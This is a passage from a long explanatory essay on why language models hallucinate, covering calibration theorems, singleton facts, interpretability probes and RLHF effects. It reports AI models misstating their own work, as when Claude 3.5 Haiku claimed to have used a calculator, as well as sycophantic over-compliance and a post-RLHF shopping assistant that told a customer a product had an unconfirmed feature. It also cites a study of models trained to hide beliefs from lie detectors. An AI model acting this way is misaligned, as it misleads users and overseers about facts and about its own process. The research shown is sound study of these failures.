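The theorem's proof covers the two mistakes the rule can make, the first of which is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the rule accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates any error the rule accepts more than twice as often as that error appears in the test.

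The rule can also reject a valid text. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 10% of the training text. A calibrated model then also puts 10% of its own output among rejected texts. Nearly all of that 10% must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the wrongly rejected ones count for only 5% of it, which gives the factor of two again.

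The example of a single birthday shows how tight the theorem's bound can be. Suppose the training text always gives a date, "I don't know" isn't an option, and a model with no information about Kalai spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them, including the right one. The rule therefore misclassifies every valid text but no errors, for a misclassification rate of 50%. It accepts none of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

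If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, a model that always gives it never makes an error. The rule still rejects the right date, so the misclassification rate is still 50%. But the rule now accepts all of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. Such a model predicts the training text very poorly, because that text always gives dates.

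### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The theorem guarantees errors only if δ is small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text. Suppose the accepted texts make up 60% of a model's output but 70% of the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the cross-entropy.

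Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which this adjustment changes the cross-entropy equals δ in magnitude. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would therefore improve the model. A model that is flexible enough to make the adjustment and has trained until small changes no longer help should have a δ close to zero. Measurements on real base models are consistent with this.

The theorem covers very bad predictors as well as good ones, because a calibrated model can still be useless. It gives no reason to expect that a better design would be exempt while the training objective stays the same.

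### Facts that appear once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how often the rule misclassifies, which is possible for facts with no pattern. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. A question is a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

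The share of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, is a good estimate of how often a fresh example would concern something new. An example removed from the training data can stand in for a fresh one, and the remaining data lack its answer only if it is a singleton. Kalai and colleagues trace this idea to Alan Turing. A model could have memorised the singletons themselves. The errors come from the unseen facts, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are.

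The proof, which is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a neat trick. If the training data never answer a question, the trained model cannot depend on the right answer. One can therefore pretend that the answer was picked only after training had finished. Whatever the model's probabilities are, the accept-or-reject rule will then be wrong half the time on average for that question. The misclassification rate is at least about half the share of unseen facts, and the factor of two in the theorem turns that half back into the whole. With a probability of at least 99%:

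error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for the chance that the training data are an unlucky sample, and it shrinks as the data grow.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a million training examples, subtracting 2/364 (0.5%) and the sampling term (11.8%) from 20% leaves a lower bound of about 7.7% on the error rate. With ten billion examples, the sampling term is under 0.2% and the bound is about 19.3%.

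Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to all other questions. The last column of the table gives the upper bound they prove for this model's error rate, which again holds with a probability of at least 99%.

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorising model |
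|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound is useless with only 100,000 examples, because the sampling term exceeds the singleton rate. With a lot of data, the lower and upper bounds almost meet, so no one could prove a much higher minimum without adding assumptions.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That is a fair approximation for large datasets, but the 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If ten documents mention a birthday, eight of them Einstein's and two those of two obscure people, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The error rate also assumes that questions come up as often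 as they do in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the formula suggests.

More training text doesn't necessarily remove singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows, and that developers delete duplicate documents. They suggest the minutes of public meetings as a source of facts that nobody repeats, and the later papers add obituaries.

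### Letter counting, copied errors and invented references

A model can also fail on questions whose answers follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The word is in the question, so the information isn't missing in the way a birthday is, though the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the right number.

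The paper calls an error a poor-model error when it arises because no setting of the model's parameters would let its probabilities separate valid texts from errors. The general theorem covers this case too, since the high misclassification rate leads to a high error rate. The paper's clearest example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give both the same answer, and it will be wrong at least half the time on average.

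Language models also make false statements because of errors in the training text, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text in their proofs, so they expect real error rates to be higher. They also mention errors on questions unlike anything in the training text, and on questions whose answers would take too long to compute, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message.

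These are all competence gaps in a broad sense, but they have different remedies. Supplying the missing fact helps with a birthday, but letter counting requires a better method. A model that has absorbed a misconception might have no sign of uncertainty to act on.

Invented references fit this explanation less well. They are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have filed court documents citing cases a chatbot made up. But real books and articles are rarely singletons, because authors list them on web pages and CVs, indexes include them, and other authors cite them. Kalai and Vempala concluded that models have no statistical need to invent references, and Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in the Nature paper. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which makes invented references a poor-model error, like miscounting letters.

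This may well be right, since a model has to fit a vast number of other facts into the same parameters, but they offer it as a possibility and do not test it. The general theorem also doesn't explain why a model can't tell real references from fake ones by their probabilities. It implies only that a calibrated model which can't do so will produce fakes. The part of the theory that predicts an error rate from the data therefore does not cover invented references, which are one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination and a favourite example of those who call chatbots bullshitters.

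### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the share of monofacts, which are facts that appear only once in the training data. They did this by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word by looking only at the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement gave an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

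Hallucination rose with the share of monofacts, as the theory predicts. The size of the increase is harder to assess, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the monofact share, and miscalibration rose too. At 100% monofacts and 50% hallucination, miscalibration has to account for at least about 50 points. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, and they use the bound as a qualitative guide.

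They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Again, data with fewer one-off facts led to fewer hallucinations. The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it becomes less calibrated, which they tested by repeating a small part of the training data many times. In the smaller T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, giving 5% of the examples ten times the usual weight near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%.

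The effect of repeating examples depended on timing in a way the theory does not predict. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little or no difference in any of the models.

The method also doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by having the models write biographies without specifying the subjects, and a model that writes mostly about the people it learned best will make fewer mistakes on this test. It can't do that when a user asks about a particular person. When Miao and Kearns asked for specific facts about particular people, the T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the intervention, while the same model without the intervention kept slowly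 improving.

The experiments are good evidence that one-off facts drive hallucination in small models trained on tidy data. They are weaker evidence about large models trained on the whole web, where nobody has counted the one-off facts. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, so it is not a fully independent check. The bigram result still helps explain the cause, because a bigram model is a table of word counts that cannot recognise or disregard ignorance, and it still produces false statements at a rate that rises with the share of one-off facts.

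### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in their work. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, which follows if the share of unseen facts is larger than a small error term. The second is that its hallucination rate is roughly equal to that share. Both claims are about calibrated models, and developers can build a model that isn't calibrated.

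Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models. They count any difference between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination. They list all the models of a given kind, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. Then they construct a "ground truth" in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

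The mathematics is sound, but the argument defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. A real fact such as Kalai's birthday does not depend on what any model answers. Xu and colleagues also list some real tasks that exceed what current models can compute, such as writing out every string of a given length, which takes time exponential in that length. Failing at such a task is a limitation, but it is a different problem from making up a date.

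Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept Xu and colleagues' theorem but deny that it matters in practice. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice. They prove that enough training data of good enough quality can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They argue that real models fail because of their data or algorithms, not because of the limits described by computability theory. This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it helps little with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because "enough data" would have to include the facts themselves.

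*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) describes researchers as divided over whether hallucination is correctable or follows from the transformer architecture. It takes the second view and cites Xu and colleagues in support. But their argument applies to every computable system, whatever its architecture, so it can't show that the transformer architecture is the cause.

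The simplest objection to inevitability is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers what it can look up in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated, as their theorem requires. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult an outside source of knowledge. But they argue that a useful model must answer some questions that its training data did not contain, and that it will then be wrong in some possible world.

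Both sides are right, one about generalisation and the other about arbitrary facts. A system that generalises will sometimes generalise wrongly, and the calculator with a database avoids this only by being much less useful than a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. But generalising doesn't help a model with birthdays. If it doesn't have the date, it gives up only a 1-in-365 chance of guessing correctly when it abstains. Any model that can detect that it lacks an arbitrary fact, and is free to abstain, can therefore in principle avoid hallucinating it.

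### Ignorance in a faithful predictor

A base model isn't free to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, and adding "I don't know" to its training text doesn't help much. Suppose that nine out of ten documents that mention an obscure person's birthday give the date, and the tenth says that it is unknown. If the training text never mentioned a particular person, an ideal predictor should say "I don't know" 10% of the time when asked for that person's birthday and spread the other 90% over the possible dates. It abstains as often as the writers of its training text lacked the date. Not having the date itself makes it spread its guesses more widely, but doesn't make it guess less often.

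Defenders of the competence-gap reading can point out that the errors appear where information is missing, but the errors also come from doing the training task well, which favours the indifference reading. A diagram in the Nature paper describes next-word prediction as optimising "plausibility, not correctness", which is nearly the first premise of Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Kalai and Vempala add that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Such a model could be able to recognise that it did not know a date and would still produce one.

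Neither reading is therefore entirely right, at least for base models. Indifference cannot explain which questions the model gets wrong. But the model's answering does not have to come from a failure to recognise that it lacks the fact, because pretraining gives it no reason to abstain even when it does recognise this. Its output can still track the truth, as with the capital of France, though it is almost as likely to answer when it lacks the fact as when it has it.

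The proofs describe models before post-training, but the chatbots people use have all been post-trained. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but each chatbot invented a different expansion. Pretraining explains where the tendency to invent answers comes from, but it cannot explain why that tendency survives training meant to remove it.

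The proofs also do not rule out that these models had a usable signal of their ignorance. The Is-It-Valid test measures whether a model's probabilities separate the right date from the wrong ones. A model that has never seen the date will fail, but its failure could be easy to detect, because no date is much more probable than the other 364. The test also uses only the probabilities of whole texts, and a model's internal activity might contain information that those probabilities do not show.

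## Whether models can tell that they do not know, and whether it changes the answer

The birthday example could not show whether DeepSeek-V3 contained any sign that it was guessing. Researchers were looking for such signs before ChatGPT existed, first in the probabilities models assign to their answers and later in the network's internal activity.

### How well models predict their own mistakes

Early language models were bad at telling when they did not know an answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the probabilities the models assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were right.

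Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got much better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled with letters, the largest model was well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size and with examples in the prompt. The letters matter because a model that has to write out its answer splits its probability between correct answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

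The models' accuracy fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples did not help. A model only has to find the most likely name to pick the first president from a list, but to pick "none of the above" it has to judge that every name is unlikely, which is closer to what it must do to abstain.

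Kadavath and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words and then asked them whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True". With examples in the prompt, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Without examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was not very informative. For short answers, showing the model several of its own attempts at the question helped. If the attempts name four different presidents, the prompt contains evidence that the model is unsure.

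In a further experiment, they trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they labelled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times in the training data. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the mathematics score to 0.75.

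This shows that the model had enough information to predict many of its errors, but not that it was using that information, since Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole network to extract it. The predictor could also have learned which questions are hard for everybody, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own knowledge than each other's, so at least part of the signal seems to be about the model itself.

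Nearly all of these tests used base models. A version that had gone through RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. In a choice between two options, that setting lowers a probability of 95% to about 76%. It doesn't change which option the model ranks higher, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 likewise found worse calibration after post-training.

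### Semantic entropy

Calibration is harder to measure without lettered options, because many wordings can express the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. The later Nature paper with the sotorasib example used it to detect arbitrary errors.

The method is to ask the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out the groups are:

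H = −Σ p(*c*) log₂ p(*c*)

In the simplest version, p(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. If ten answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" all mean Paris, whether worded as "Paris", "It's in Paris" or "In the French capital", they form one group and H is 0. If a model is asked for someone's birthday ten times and answers 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice, H is about 1.5. Ten different dates would give 3.3, the highest possible value for ten answers.

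A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up. A low value is less informative, because the value is zero whether the model repeats a correct answer ten times or a popular misconception ten times.

Semantic entropy is also measured from outside the model, since the model generates the first answer without access to the other nine. Researchers have to examine the network's activity to find out whether anything in it responds to uncertainty within a single run.

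### Probes and the objection that they do not find belief

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. To build a truth probe, researchers give a model many true and false sentences, record the activity each one causes, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activity contains something related to truth.

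The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2024 that probes may detect something other than belief. A probe picks up anything that separates its training examples. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it also combines words that often occur together, so a probe might be detecting familiar combinations instead of truth. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can even do well on randomly assigned labels. And if the model never used the information a probe reads, it would be odd to call that information a belief, however accurate the probe.

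A recent test of lie detectors supports the objection. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities had done reasonably well when a prompt induced an ordinary model to lie, and across 31 open models they worked better on the more capable ones. They all performed much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector given the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

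Researchers can answer the question about hallucination without a belief detector if they have a signal that separates facts the model has from claims it is inventing. They can check such a signal against the right answers.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found similar results in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then searched the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often interpret them.

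One feature responded to known entities of all four types, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest features were in the middle layers. They also behaved as expected on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether these features affected the answer, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, the model abstained on some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it abstained on nearly all. When they altered the network so that nothing could activate that feature, it abstained much less. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects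 were weaker in the two larger models.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are parts of the network that copy information from one word's position to another's, and some of them fetch facts about an entity from the position of its name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made those heads attend less to the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about the entity.

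Ferrando and colleagues found the features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, but the features also controlled whether the chat model abstained. The base model had probably already learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training then connected that distinction to abstaining. A model can therefore finish pretraining with an internal signal that it does not know something, but with little tendency to act on it.

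### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a name the model did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", as a base model might. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

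The chat format itself activates a group of features that the researchers call "can't answer", so Haiku abstains by default. A question about Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by strengthening the known-answer features during the Batkin question. Haiku then named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

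The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by the less famous researcher Josh Batson, Haiku said it could not name one with confidence. In the Karpathy case, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku abstained.

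Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but did not have the fact it needed. Familiarity with a name is a reasonable guide to whether a model can answer a question about that person, because a model that has often seen a name has usually seen facts about the person too. This guide fails for obscure facts about fairly well-known people. DeepSeek-V3 may have made the same mistake with Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers that don't give his birthday, though only a similar experiment on that model could confirm this.

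The Karpathy error supports the competence-gap reading. Haiku's answer depended on a signal of whether it knew the answer, and that signal was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with complete indifference, which would not explain why Haiku treated Batson and Karpathy differently.

Another case from the same study fits indifference better. Haiku cannot directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a problem required it, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation and called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. Their method misses some of the network's activity, so they could not rule out a calculation. But a competence gap could explain only the number, not why the model wrote that it had used a calculator.

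Ferrando and colleagues intervened by adding a vector about twice the size of the normal activity at that point in the network, and the Anthropic researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual levels. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku abstain on the Jordan question. The experiments show that these features can change whether a model answers, but other parts of the network probably also contribute to the decision.

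Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signals that a model fails to act on. They compared chat models' activity just before right and wrong answers, excluding questions on which the models abstained. In a small Gemma model, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about unknown or undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

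This is the most direct evidence that a signal was present while the model answered anyway, but the signal is weak. With an AUROC of 0.73, a randomly chosen right answer has a 27% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a model that abstained whenever the feature was active would also withhold many right answers.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also have a fact and still give a false answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, designed a way to find such cases. They asked three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each question six times, with three example questions and answers in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and set aside the rest.

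They then asked the known questions again in four other settings. In the "truthful" setting, they requested factual and precise answers. In the "persona" setting, they wrote the request in the voice of a fictional character. The "Alice-Bob" setting used a story, with deliberate typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only has to get half the questions right. The "snowballing" setting began with three wrong answers to other questions. The table gives the lowest and highest share of known questions that the three models got wrong in each setting.

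| Setting | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Natural Questions (questions from web searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Llama correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original setting but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. Such errors are reported as shares of the questions that a model could answer, so the figures don't measure what proportion of all hallucinations occur even though the model knows the answer.

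The truthful setting is less mild than it looks, because its prompt contained one example instead of the original three, and that change may have caused some of the errors. Snowballing also has a simple explanation in text prediction, since a fourth wrong answer is a likely continuation after three. The model has the fact but its output follows the pattern of the text, as the indifference reading predicts. But the effect is limited, since the models still answered more than three quarters of the known questions correctly after seeing three wrong answers.

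Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the rest of the prompt. It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, dataset and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown questions. This is what we would expect if the models had the facts for the known questions but failed to use them, and lacked the facts for the unknown ones.

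The models' internal activity also differed somewhat between right answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. A linear classifier using that activity distinguished the three correctly 60–70% of the time in the snowballing setting and about half the time in the other settings, compared with 33% for guessing.

In a follow-up experiment, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*) tested whether models are unsure when they wrongly answer a question they can otherwise answer correctly. They used the Alice-Bob story and a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

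Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the certainty threshold, so abstaining when unsure would not have prevented them. Post-training made the problem worse. About a fifth of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model, compared with at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

Simhi and colleagues found that the same questions produced these confident errors under both prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one prompt did so under both. Random selections of the same number of errors overlapped by about 4%.

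In the Alice-Bob prompt, however, a high probability on a wrong answer may reflect confidence about how the story continues rather than about the fact. The prompt describes Bob as the weaker student and says that it is better to guess than not to answer, so a wrong answer fits his character. This explanation works less well for the child's request, which gives the model no reason to play someone who gets things wrong.

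### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, offered a different account of why models answer when they should abstain. They tried to predict hallucinations from individual neurons, the basic units of the network, in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten, never abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the key words of its answer, then fitted a classifier that could use only a few neurons. It selected about 1 to 35 of every 100,000.

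The classifiers correctly labeled 70–84% of new TriviaQA answers as true or false, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse than the random-neuron classifiers.

The neurons' activity could reflect missing knowledge, a willingness to answer without it, or both. Gao and colleagues compared facts a model knew with facts it did not know and made up. They did not compare made-up answers with cases where the model declined to answer about equally unknown facts, which would have isolated the willingness to answer.

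Gao and colleagues' main evidence for a willingness to answer comes from interventions in which they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. They tested the models with false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), misleading documents, users who challenged a correct answer, and harmful requests. Stronger activity generally made the models more compliant in all four tests, though the increase was not always steady. In the smallest model, for instance, agreement with mistaken users rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response would be untrue or unsafe.

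If the same neurons make a model invent a fact and abandon a correct answer when a user objects, its answers depend partly on what the user seems to want, which is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to a person with a poor memory. But the neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, and post-training barely changed these neurons. Base models aren't trained to please users, so "compliance" may be too specific a word for what the neurons do. They could make a model accept whatever its prompt presupposes, which is useful for predicting text.

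Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated parts of the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifier still detected hallucinations, with AUROCs from 0.61 on questions from web searches to 0.97 on biomedical questions. But of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma, 19 had activity closely matching that of neurons it had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often produced a different set, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions. The method seems to find a signal that many neurons share and to pick a few of them more or less arbitrarily.

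The interventions had small effects. Switching off the selected "hallucination neurons" in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong answers, so accuracy may have fallen because the model abstained more, as Gao and colleagues would predict, or because it worked less well. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention damaged other abilities. They also did not repeat the tests with false premises, mistaken users and harmful requests, so the evidence for a link to over-compliance still comes from the original experiments.

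### Signals that are absent, wrong or ignored

Most hallucination tests only record whether the answer was right, so they cannot sort errors by the model's internal signals. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises these tests for treating a highly confident wrong answer the same as a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty. The experiments on internal signals allow a rough classification of errors, though mostly for fairly small open models.

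The signal may sometimes be absent, such as when a model has learned a misconception. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because failing to find a signal doesn't prove that there was none. Gao and colleagues' neuron classifiers misclassified 16–30% of TriviaQA answers, but that figure includes true answers labeled false, and another method might have caught some of the false answers they missed.

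In other cases the signal is present but wrong, as when Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and treated the question as one it could answer. If certainty is the signal, the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found are also examples of this. They made up 10–40% of errors on known questions. Together with the error rates from the 2024 experiment, this suggests that confident errors affected very roughly 0.4–6% of known questions in the Alice-Bob setting. Neither experiment measured how common confident errors are when the model lacks the fact.

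The remaining 60–90% of errors on known questions fell below the certainty threshold. The low probabilities signaled possible error, but the models answered anyway. The prompts also gave them little reason to abstain, since the examples always supplied an answer. A rule that made the models abstain below the threshold would have prevented these errors, but it would also have blocked some correct answers.

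Commercial models may also ignore signals that they don't know an answer. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained so selectively that it almost certainly had some usable signal of which questions it could answer. If o4-mini had a similar signal, it could have avoided most of its wrong answers without any new facts, but we can't tell from the test scores whether it had one.

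## How training for approval separates claims from beliefs

The people who rate answers for RLHF often can't check whether an answer is true. If a made-up date seems more helpful to them than "I don't know", RLHF will make the model more likely to give the made-up date, even if it has a good internal signal that it is guessing.

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed preference judgments from one of Anthropic's datasets and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of agreeing with users instead of correcting them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

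*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues from the way RLHF works that it makes models indifferent to truth. Its reasoning is that ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that a truer answer earns no extra reward. This is too strong as a general claim, because RLHF does reward truth where raters can check it. A rater who knows the capital of France, for example, will mark down "Lyon". The argument works better where raters can't check, but finding out how far a model's claims then depart from what it represents as true takes an experiment.

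### A shopping assistant with a list of facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with a chatbot for an online shop. The customer sees the prices of three products and asks which has a particular feature. The chatbot's prompt lists eight features of each product, but the customer can't see this list.

The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios by changing one entry in the product list, which showed whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer requested. In one version it had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in the third the entry was something like "not specified". They changed the cheapest product's entry because the customer most wants to hear about a bargain with the right feature.

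This design avoids a common problem in hallucination research, that nobody can be sure what a model learned in pretraining. The prompt contains either the fact or a statement that it is missing, so the model doesn't need an internal signal that it doesn't know the fact.

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest microwave oven with a quick-start button. Ovens A ($471) and C ($566) had the button, and the list did not specify whether oven B ($377) did. Before RLHF, the model described all three correctly but recommended C as cheaper than A, a simple mistake about prices that looks like a competence gap. After RLHF, the model listed all three ovens as having the button and recommended B. In doing so, it ignored a line in the prompt and gave the customer a more welcome answer.

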